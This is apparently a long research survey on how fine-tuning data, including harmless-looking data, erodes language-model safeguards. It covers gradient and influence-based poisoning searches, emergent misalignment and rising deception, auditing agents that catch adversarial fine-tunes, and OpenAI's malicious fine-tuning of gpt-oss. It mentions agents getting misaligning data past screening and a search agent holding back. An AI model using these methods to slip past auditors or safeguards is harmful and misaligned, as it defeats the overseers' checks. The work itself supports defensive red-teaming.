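The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In a model with two parameters, for example, gradients of (2, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 5, so a step with η = 0.01 lowers the loss on the harmful answer by about 0.05. Training on z has therefore made the harmful answer more probable, even though z contains nothing harmful.

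To rank the examples in a dataset, He and colleagues took the average gradient g_harm over a few harmful requests with compliant answers, and the average gradient g_safe over the same requests with refusals. They scored each harmless example z as ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩, where g(z) is the example's normalized gradient. They also tried a method that takes less compute. It compares the model's internal representations of the examples (the numbers it computes while processing them) and needs no gradients.

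They tested the rankings by training Llama-2-7b-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked examples and counting how many of 520 harmful requests it fully answered, compared with none before this training.

| 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Highest-ranked by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Highest-ranked by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |

For comparison, training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. The choice of harmless data therefore mattered a great deal, and a ranking made before training could find the most damaging examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or math problems. The Alpaca selections also did more damage than random examples to three other models, including one from a different developer, but the gap was smaller. Llama-3-8B-Chat went from 25.9% to 57.0% with the selection by representation.

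Small changes to the method could reverse a ranking. Without the refusal term g_safe, the highest-ranked Dolly examples led to a rate of only 4.9%, while the lowest-ranked led to 47.9%. The representation method failed in the same way on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where its top 100 examples led to 18.3% and its bottom 100 to 47.3%. Anyone who used either score to approve low-ranked data as safe would have approved the more damaging examples. Even the full gradient method's lowest-ranked Dolly examples did somewhat more damage than random ones (17.5% against 8.2%, with wide variation between runs).

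The approximation also covers only the first training step, and it scores examples one at a time, though they can interact. Influence functions instead estimate how the trained model would change if an example were added or removed.

Reddy and colleagues simplified the gradient calculation enough to rank all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight processors. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers, trained three small models on the rest, and attacked each model by optimizing a string of text to append to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 37% of the time on the Qwen model, down from 47.7% without filtering, and its success rate fell by seven or eight percentage points on the other two. Removing the same number of examples based on a language model's judgment of their content made almost no difference,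 so gradients contain information that the text lacks. However, most of the vulnerability remained, and removing 40% of the data instead of 20% eliminated the improvement in the one model they tried.

Emergent misalignment was much harder to predict. Reddy and colleagues took the original 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples and compared their gradients with those of the harmful answers that fine-tuned models later gave. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example resembles those answers more than a random secure example does, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

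| Model used to compute the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

Mistral's gradients connected the code to the harmful answers quite well after training, but did slightly worse than chance before it. Even the before-training test used harmful answers from a model that had already become misaligned, which a real forecaster would not have. The method can help explain the damage afterwards, but it could not have predicted it in this case.

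### Projecting data onto traits

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, proposed measuring how far a dataset leans toward a particular trait. The method has three steps. First, the researcher collects answers in which the model shows the trait, such as malice, and answers in which it doesn't, and averages the model's internal activations over each group. The difference between the averages is a direction v, the persona vector. Next, for each training example with prompt x and answer y, the researcher compares the activations h(x, y) with the activations h(x, y₀) for the answer y₀ that the model would have given itself, and computes

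**s = ⟨h(x, y) − h(x, y₀), v⟩ / ‖v‖,**

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The last step is to average s over the dataset. A large positive average means that the data are further along the trait's direction than the model's own answers, so imitating them should push the model that way.

*Concept Influence* (2026) credits this work with showing that persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will give a model a particular trait. The paper combines such vectors with gradients to identify that data more accurately. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a related idea, filtering out training examples whose internal features lie close to toxic ones.

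The main weakness of projection is that the same data can move a model differently along the direction under different training methods. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a model with 32 billion parameters. Training it on insecure code with LoRA moved it toward the misaligned persona, but training all its parameters on the same data did not. In one full-parameter run, steering the model away from the persona during training raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. A projection that ignores the training procedure will therefore be wrong for some procedures. The researcher also has to decide in advance which traits to look for.

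### Forecasting from the whole dataset

One possible way to predict a dataset's effect is to have a capable language model read the data and guess. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which sets out prediction before training as a research problem, reports that neither leading models nor human annotators could spot the relevant signals. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A forecaster has to give the probability that a given dataset will clearly increase a given failure in a given model.

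The test set had 426 such questions about the five strongest models, using datasets the forecasters had not seen. The failure increased in about 22% of cases. Leading language models that read a sample of the data reached AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, so some were no better than chance. Models that forecast the effect on themselves did worse, with an AUC of 0.448.

Chen and colleagues got much better results by splitting up the task. An AI agent reads the dataset and rates how coherently it pushes toward the failure in question and how broadly it pushes toward misbehavior. A simple statistical model combines the two ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the target model already is to it. The method reached an AUC of 0.801. On a test set balanced between cases where the failure increased and cases where it didn't, 69.7% of the forecasts were right.

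The system's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.134 (lower is better). This is a modest improvement over a forecaster who always answered 22%, who would score about 0.17. Models trained on data cleaned using the forecasts did better on the multiple-choice questions in most cases, but an automated audit of GPT-4.1's open-ended conversations found no clear difference.

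A worst-case bound requires more than good average accuracy, because an attacker can look for the datasets that the forecaster gets wrong. If three forecasts in ten are wrong, there are many such datasets to find. A forecast of a 5% chance of failure also doesn't set an upper limit on the damage, since the failure could still appear.

Testing the released model more thoroughly before anyone fine-tunes it would not help much either. Its existing tendency to misbehave was the weakest of the four signals, with an AUC of only 0.410 alone. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) also proves that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee its behavior after an update. Suppose two layers of a network multiply their input by W₁ and then by W₂. Replacing them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every output unchanged, because A⁻¹A cancels. But the gradients differ, so training changes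 the two networks differently. The paper also demonstrates a model, deliberately trained to be fragile, that became misaligned after one harmless training step. Whether ordinary models are ever so fragile is unknown.

### Auditing the trained model

A fine-tuning service can test a model after training and withhold it if it fails, so it doesn't have to rely on prediction. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 to do this testing. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a safety benchmark and write code. It then gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

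The agent audited eight attacks, all of which had passed ordinary content screening, and five benign fine-tunes, with 20 independent audits of each. It caught the attack in 56.2% of the audits of attacked models when it had every tool available and the threshold was set for a 1% false-alarm rate on benign models. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once, and the one based on subliminal learning was the hardest to detect.

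| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to the two models only | 1.4% |
| Safety benchmark only | 19.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The third row of the table is a kind of prediction, since the agent could have read the data before training. Access to the trained model more than doubled the detection rate, but only in combination with the data. Several of the attacked models looked fairly safe on the ordinary benchmark and gave harmful answers only to prompts in a special form, which the agent had to work out from the training examples. The advantage of adding model access depends on a strict limit on false alarms. By AUC, which covers all possible thresholds, the agent did slightly better with the data alone (0.849) than with every tool (0.811).

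The 1% figure is rough because it corresponds to one audit out of 100, and those audits covered only five honest models. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with all tools dropped to 6.2%. Other set-ups did better. In one, a second agent reviewed ten audits and caught 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, even though the agents could only read the data and question the models. Some of the high scores for honest models were also justified, because ordinary fine-tuning had weakened those models' safeguards.

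Even a 1% false-positive rate would be awkward for a large service. If 100 of every 100,000 training jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them, let the other 44 through, and flag about 1,000 honest customers. Only about one alarm in 19 would be genuine. Auditing is clearly worth doing, and it gives a provider information that no current forecast can, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the damage.

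### Behaviors that the harm score leaves out

Emergent misalignment can include volunteering something harmful or false in response to an innocent question, which a compliance score such as StrongREJECT would not detect. The EMERGE results show how far refusals and other behavior can diverge. The first two columns below use the score Δ, averaged over the 13 datasets, and the last shows the change in the model's refusal rate.

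| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0 |

All three Gemma models refused slightly more often after fine-tuning and became considerably more deceptive. A developer who tracked only refusals would have concluded that the models had become a little safer. Before training, the models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of these questions, so Gemma-4-31B's deception score of 0.425 means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. The results also call for caution because each combination of model and dataset was trained only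 once, and language models judged the answers.

The usual test for emergent misalignment can also miss changes in behavior. Most studies ask a short list of open-ended questions, often the same eight, and report the share of misaligned answers. When Domingues and colleagues trained their models on insecure code, the average rate on those eight questions was 0.00, yet the models' score for discrimination rose by 0.18. A dataset of faulty mathematics also scored 0.00, while deception rose by 0.31. The short test tracks the overall amount of misbehavior fairly well (a correlation of 0.84), but it is much worse at showing which behaviors have changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in their scores for at least one behavior.

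A bound on compliance or refusals therefore doesn't cover deception, discrimination or bad advice to people who asked for nothing harmful. A developer can widen the bound by measuring several behaviors and using the highest score as the harm score H, though it still won't cover any behavior left off the list. Using the average would be a mistake because, with a limit of 0.1, Gemma-4-31B would pass with its average of 0.079 even though its deception score is more than four times the limit.

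## How can the worst dataset be searched for?

Even when researchers can predict what one dataset will do, they still have to search for the dataset that would do the most harm. They can't test every candidate, because there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 examples from a pool of 10,000, and an attacker could also write new examples from scratch. Some researchers use calculus to work out which changes to the data would raise the harm score, and others guess at a dataset, train a model on it and measure the harm.

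### Bilevel optimization

The search is a bilevel optimization problem, which means that one optimization problem contains another. In the outer problem the attacker picks the data D, and in the inner problem the trainer fits a model to it:

**maximize H(θ̂(D)) over D in S, where θ̂(D) is the θ that minimizes the training loss L(D, θ).**

The attacker controls D but cares about θ̂, and finding θ̂ for each new D takes another training run.

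*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an early attack of this kind, in which the attacker knows the learning algorithm and its training data. The paper calls this assumption generally unrealistic but useful for a worst-case analysis. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) generalizes the problem using machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who knows how a student learns can design the best lesson for that student. Here the teacher is an attacker with a harmful lesson, who looks for the changes to the training data that produce the intended model with the least effort.

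Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that solves all of them. Mei and Zhu solved the problem for convex learners, which are simple models whose training loss is shaped like a bowl. The gradient is zero at the bottom of the bowl, so they replaced the inner problem of training the model with an equation that sets the gradient to zero. The attacker can differentiate this equation to find how the bottom moves when the data change, and use the result to improve the data step by step.

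One of their examples uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each winter from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 points falls by about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If the size of the attack is measured by the sum of the squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole series, changing no winter by more than about five days. If it is measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last winter, by roughly 170 days. Both attacks flatten the line, but an analyst would notice only the second. The worst dataset therefore depends heavily on how the admissible set limits the attacker.

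For some attacks, a simple search can provide both a lower and an upper bound on the worst case. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, studied a family of NP-hard attacks in which each further change to the data adds less than the one before. Under the classic guarantee for such problems, a greedy search, which always makes the best next change, reaches at least 63% of the maximum. A greedy score of 0.5 would therefore prove that the maximum is between 0.5 and about 0.79. Fine-tuning a language model has no known property that would allow this.

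The method for convex learners doesn't work for neural networks, because their loss has many low points and training usually stops before reaching any of them, so the final model depends on the whole path of training. A judge's rating of a written answer also has no gradient. The search therefore uses a smooth substitute for the harm score, such as the log-probability of a few sample harmful answers, and can subtract a penalty for lost ability. A dataset that maximizes this substitute may not maximize the harm.

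### One training step

The simplest approximation looks at a single step of training. He and colleagues used it to estimate how a harmless example affects the loss on a harmful answer, and it works the same way for the harm score H. For an example with training gradient g, a small step at learning rate η changes harm by approximately the gradient of H multiplied by the movement −ηg:

**H(θ − ηg) − H(θ) ≈ −η ∇H · g.**

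Suppose a model has two parameters, ∇H = (3, 4) and η = 0.1. Three candidate examples have these training gradients:

| Training gradient g | ∇H · g | Estimated change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −3 | +0.3 |
| (0, −1) | −4 | +0.4 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −5 | +0.5 |

All three gradients have length 1. The third points exactly opposite to ∇H, so no other gradient of that length could raise the estimate above 0.5.

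This ranking can be wrong over a long run because ∇H changes as the parameters move. Suppose the parameters a and b both start at 0 and the harm is H = 3a + 4b − 2b². The gradient at the start is (3, 4), as before, but raising b adds less harm as b grows and reduces harm once b passes 1. Assume for simplicity that each example's own gradient stays the same. After 20 steps, the first example has raised harm by 6.0, the second by 0 and the third by 4.9, so the first example, which ranked last, now raises harm the most.

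The most harmful 20-step dataset contains 12 copies of the first example and 8 of the third, and it raises harm by 6.8. A search that scores each example once, at the first step, and repeats the highest-scoring one would miss this dataset. In a real network, the examples' gradients also change during training, which makes the first-step ranking even less reliable.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate an example's effect on the end result of training, not on one step. They start from a trained model and ask how its parameters would shift if one example counted slightly more, given that the other examples pull back. The estimated effect on harm is

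**−∇H · C⁻¹g,**

where C is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, the other data hold the parameters firmly in place there, and one more example has little effect.

In the two-parameter model, suppose the loss curves four times as steeply along the second parameter as along the first, so C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The three examples then score 3, 1 and 2.6. The first example again moves from last place to first, this time because the rest of the data limits how far the other two can move the parameters.

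The Hessian of a model with two billion parameters has 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, too many to compute directly. A common shortcut, EK-FAC, approximates the matrix one layer at a time. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used it on models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They checked the estimates against a theoretical stand-in for retraining, which is weaker evidence than training new models on altered data.

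Tests that do retrain models have been less encouraging. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most affect how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They retrained four models of one to seven billion parameters with those examples deleted or counted twice. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

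Rewriting the responses in the same examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues found that this shifted the models' behavior in the intended direction, and further than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. They saw the same contrast for safety refusals. The influence scores were therefore poor estimates of the effect of reweighting an example, but they were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

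Other work also finds partial success. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained small GPT-2-type models and found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property in question. *Concept Influence* attributes some errors to standard influence functions' tendency to favor training text that shares words with the test answer. This tendency is a serious weakness when searching for harmless-looking data. According to *Delta-Influence*, EK-FAC and another popular method, TRAK, often fail to trace a poisoned model's odd behavior back to the examples that caused it.

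A searcher can also use influence functions to edit examples. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each of 2,000 trials, they subtly edited 100 of 45,000 training images to make a small classifier mislabel one chosen photograph. The probability of the wrong label rose in every trial, and the wrong label became the classifier's top choice in 37% of trials, up from 10% before the edits. They retrained the classifier for only the last of its ten passes through the data, which favors an influence estimate made near the end of training.

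The method worked less well on language models, even tiny ones. It mostly amplified behavior the model had already learned, and it worked poorly when the model was confident of the right answer. Edits designed for one kind of image classifier sometimes worked on another kind, but usually less well.

### Gradient matching

Gradient matching avoids estimating the model that training will produce. The attacker computes the gradient that would teach the model the unwanted behavior, then alters permitted examples until their combined gradient points the same way. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients measures how well they match, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the two-parameter model, the most harmful direction for a training gradient is (−0.6, −0.8), and the three candidates have cosines of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

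Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) developed the method for image classifiers in *Witches' Brew*. The attacker wants a newly trained classifier to mislabel one particular photograph, but may only slightly alter a small share of the training images and must leave their labels correct. The researchers proved that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, every step brings the model closer to mislabeling the photograph. In practice, they aligned the gradients for only one set of parameters, taken from an already trained model, and relied on the alignment also holding for other parameters.

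Changing 0.05% of the images in ImageNet made a newly trained classifier misclassify a chosen photograph 80% of the time. Preparing the images took under four hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Geiping and colleagues estimated that an earlier method, which differentiates through a few training steps for many partly trained models, would have taken more than 500 days.

The results depend on how closely the attacker's model resembles the victim's. On a CIFAR-10 benchmark, images designed with one type of network succeeded 45% of the time against that type, 36% against a similar one and 8% against a less similar one. Designing the images with six models of three types raised the 8% rate to 35%. A search that uses a model unlike the victim's can therefore make a dataset look much safer than it is.

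### Metagradients

A metagradient is the derivative of the final model's score with respect to a choice made before training, such as how much weight w each example gets. The one-step formula is the special case in which training has only one step, as *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) points out. For a full run, the metagradient for example i adds up its effect through every step:

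**dH/dwᵢ = Σₜ (∂H/∂θₜ₊₁) · (∂θₜ₊₁/∂wᵢ).**

The first factor is how much the final harm depends on the parameters after step t, including everything that happens to them later. The second is how far the example's weight moves the parameters at that step.

In the two-parameter model, a searcher could start with 20 copies of the third example, which does the most harm in a single step. Training ends at a = 1.2 and b = 1.6, where ∇H is (3, −2.4). The metagradients show that one more copy of the first example would add about 0.3 to the harm, while one more copy of the third would slightly reduce it. The searcher replaces a copy of the third with a copy of the first and repeats the calculation. In this simple case, the swaps lead to the best mixture, 12 copies of the first example and 8 of the third.

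The calculation runs backwards from the last training step, so it needs the parameters at every step in reverse order. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) took this idea from convex learners toward neural networks, but it remained too computationally demanding for large ones. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made it practical with REPLAY, which saves a few checkpoints and reruns parts of the training to recover the other states. For 1,000 steps, one version would hold on the order of 30 saved states instead of 1,000 and run the training about four times.

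Exact metagradients are often useless for ordinary training runs, because tiny changes in the data can change the result erratically. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite metagradients. They had to adjust the network and the training procedure until the result varied smoothly with the data. These changes slightly reduced accuracy.

They then used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which lowered an image classifier's overall accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one percentage point, so anyone relying on that attack would have thought the classifier almost immune. The altered images had a smaller effect on a classifier trained in the ordinary way, lowering its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

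*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) tested how well metagradients predict the effect of changing the data. The researchers removed a random 1% of the training examples, retrained the model, and compared the predicted loss on a test example with the actual loss. Across many such removals, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The older methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, had a correlation of 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B.

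| Method | Compute cost | Largest models tried | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 20–100 times slower than MAGIC for one test image | 52 billion parameters | At most 0.25 correlation with retraining on an image classifier, about zero on Gemma-2B |
| Gradient matching | Under 4 GPU hours to alter ImageNet | ImageNet classifiers such as ResNet-50 | 45% success on the same type of network, 8% on a dissimilar one |
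| Metagradients (MAGIC) | 3–5 training runs per quantity predicted | 2 billion parameters | 0.96–0.97 correlation with retraining when 1% of the data changes |

The comparison in the first row reverses when there are many test examples. MAGIC then takes more computation than EK-FAC, because it needs a separate calculation for each prediction, while EK-FAC's computation hardly increases. A search for the worst dataset can avoid most of MAGIC's extra computation by first averaging the harm over all test prompts, since MAGIC can treat the average as a single prediction.

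A correlation of 0.97 does not show that MAGIC can find the worst dataset, because Ilyas and Engstrom removed examples at random, and the predictions became less accurate when they removed 20%. Someone who writes the whole dataset can change much more of it than that. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the order of the examples and all other randomness, so the predictions apply to one particular training run. A metagradient is reliable for small changes to a known dataset, so a search has to recalculate it after each round of changes. Even then, the search may stop at a dataset that no small change would make worse, although a very different one would be worse.

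Larger models require more shortcuts. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) divides the training run into segments and differentiates through one at a time, which makes the calculation feasible but gives up exactness over the whole run. Methods that need less computation may be good enough for deciding what to include in a dataset. *Concept Influence* reports that simple first-order approximations matched or outperformed standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster.

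Text is harder to optimize than images because an attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can't make a similarly small change to a word. One solution is to choose examples from an existing pool. Engstrom and colleagues did this for a harmless purpose, using metagradients to select from 270,679 instruction examples. Training Gemma-2B on the selected examples raised its score on a reasoning test by 1.5 percentage points compared with training on the whole pool. A search for the worst dataset that used this method could find only the worst subset of the pool.

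*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* removes that limit by training a second language model to write the data, with metagradients as its reward. In one demonstration, the second model rephrased Wikipedia articles so that ordinary training on them would encode a QR code in the final layer of another model's weights. A reader of the paraphrases would have no reason to expect this. A searcher could in principle use the same approach to look for harmless-seeming text that damages safeguards, as long as they can express the damage as a smooth function.

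### Searching without gradients

Many searches work by proposing a dataset, training a model on it, scoring the model and trying again, without using gradients with respect to the data. This works with any harm score, including a human expert's judgment, and it measures the effect of the complete training run. But each run gives only one score for the whole dataset, so measuring the separate effects of 10,000 examples by removing them one at a time would take 10,000 runs. A metagradient estimates the effect of every example with about as much compute as a few runs.

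The easiest way to choose candidates is to take them from a library of known attacks and tune the training settings, as TamperBench does. The results are repeatable and easy to compare across models. However, the library contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

Similar results from the attacks in a library are weak evidence that those attacks have reached the maximum damage. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the best available attacks on simple linear classifiers, with poisoned examples amounting to 3% of the clean data. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any given dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets. Error rose by less than four percentage points on some handwritten-digit tasks and by more than 30 on a collection of emails.

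The digit tasks could be naturally robust, or all the attacks could share a weakness. Suya and colleagues found that properties of the data, such as how well separated the classes are, explain much of the difference. But they say that estimating the best possible attack on real benchmark datasets is very challenging, even for these simple models.

Experts can supply data that no library or public pool contains. This matters most for added ability, because a search through existing text can't find knowledge that the text lacks. OpenAI used specialist data for this reason when it tested its own open-weight model. Experts can also tell when a confident answer is wrong, which StrongREJECT can't do. But they can test only a few ideas, and they are likely to choose data whose harmful effect makes sense to a person. They would probably not think of number sequences that transmit misalignment, or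 of the lists and math problems that weakened refusals in He and colleagues' experiments.

AI agents can test far more ideas than human experts. An agent writes or selects a dataset, starts a training run, reads the scores and revises the data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues automated this kind of research to get their misaligning data past safety screening. An agent can also combine the other approaches, for example by starting from a library attack and using gradients to choose the next change.

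An agent may still keep returning to ideas that are common in its own training data. Its safeguards may also make it refuse the task or hold back, in which case a low score would reflect the agent's reluctance rather than the target model's robustness. If the judge has a flaw, a long search will tend to find it.

Large searches also overstate their best result. Suppose 100 datasets all have a true harm score of 0.60, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured score will average about 0.675. A searcher should therefore retest the winning model on new prompts and repeat the training with a different random seed before reporting the score as a lower bound.

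Large target models take a lot of compute to fine-tune, which limits every kind of search. A team can search on a small model and test only the best candidates on the large one, but the results with image classifiers show that an attack can lose much of its effect when transferred to another model. Thinking Machines lists a related open question: whether experiments with small training budgets can predict how much safeguards would weaken under larger ones. Until someone answers it, a failed search on a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

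### Containing the dataset and the model

A successful search produces a dataset that an attacker could use. This hardly matters for a classifier that mistakes one photograph for another, and Geiping et al. and Rosser et al. both published their code. Red teams, which attack a model on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses, have to be more careful with language models.

A team can often avoid creating the hazard by studying a harmless stand-in. For example, it can test a search method by hiding a QR code in a model's weights or changing how often the model declines unanswerable questions. A stand-in can show how well the method searches, but it can't give the harm score of a particular release. To measure that, the team has to train on harmful data.

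The dataset a search finds needs at least as much protection as the model fine-tuned on it. The dataset is much smaller, since ten examples fit on a page or two, and it may work on other models, as the examples selected by He and colleagues did. Deleting the harmful model therefore leaves most of the risk if the data survive. The search program also needs protection, because anyone who has it can produce new datasets after the old ones are deleted.

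A red team can keep all three on isolated machines, give access only to the people who need it, and log every copy. It should run the harmful model without internet access or outside tools, particularly when an AI agent runs the search. After testing, it can delete the weights and keep only an encrypted copy of the data, or delete the data too if it can accept that nobody can repeat the test. Public results can include the harm scores, the size of the search and the general type of data, but not the examples or the steps for building them.

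Withholding the dataset makes the result harder to check. Outsiders can't tell whether the dataset was any good at causing damage, and a developer has an incentive to report a weak search that found little. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent evaluator examine the data and rerun the training on the developer's machines. The case for withholding the data is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall or repair copies people have already downloaded. A fine-tuning service can at least block a dataset it knows about.

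## What have developers found by fine-tuning their own models for harm before release?

In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two new open-weight models, OpenAI tested it with what Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what it could do. Developers of open-weight models have often estimated misuse risk from how frequently the released version refuses unsafe prompts, which is a poor guide to the risk when anyone can train the refusals away.

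### The attacker OpenAI simulated

The attacker is assumed to have skill and a seven-figure computing budget, but to be unable to train a comparable model from scratch. This assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors, which would also cost seven figures, about $4.2 million, at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The attacker mainly lacks the experience, the data and the many trial runs needed before a final one.

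The simulated attacker was unusually strong in one respect. Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and few outsiders have anything comparable.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but OpenAI didn't fine-tune gpt-oss for it because the model was far from High in that area and a little more training seemed unlikely to change this.

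The first step was anti-refusal training, which used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team tested this version separately, which helps distinguish the effect of lost refusals from the effect of added skill. They then trained further versions to be more capable in each of the two fields.

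OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. In the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that scored below o3 would presumably be below the threshold too.

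### Biology

The biology version learned to browse the web while answering questions, and trained on a mixture of public, internal and synthetic data. Some of that data targeted the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Assembling it took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so a novice working alone probably couldn't arrange as much help as the test provides.

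The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on four internal tests. The baselines are not all calculated the same way. For example, the 80% baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers, and the 36.4% baseline is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
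| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological risk | About 20%, exceeded | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is rarely written down | 80%, not reached | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54%, not reached | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4%, not reached | Lower | Significantly higher |

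The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. In its model card, OpenAI reports o3 as the best model on Tacit Knowledge as well. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and the model card covers the released version, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include, so OpenAI compared them itself and found both competitive with the fine-tuned model.

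Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. Removing refusals mattered mainly on Gryphon Free Response, where refusals had kept the released model's score at zero. The other tests consist mostly of harmless questions that the model already answered, so any gain there had to come from browsing or new skill. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not improve the scores.

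Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. On most of the tests, an existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before fine-tuning. The clearest exception is TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss led both before and after fine-tuning.

### Cybersecurity

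The team trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or decoding a hidden message. They used the easier challenges for training and kept the professional-level ones for testing. They also used five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attack takes several connected steps.

The training had little effect. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. OpenAI puts the gap at three percentage points. No model, including o3, solved any cyber range without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success when models received hints, while the model card reports none even with hints.

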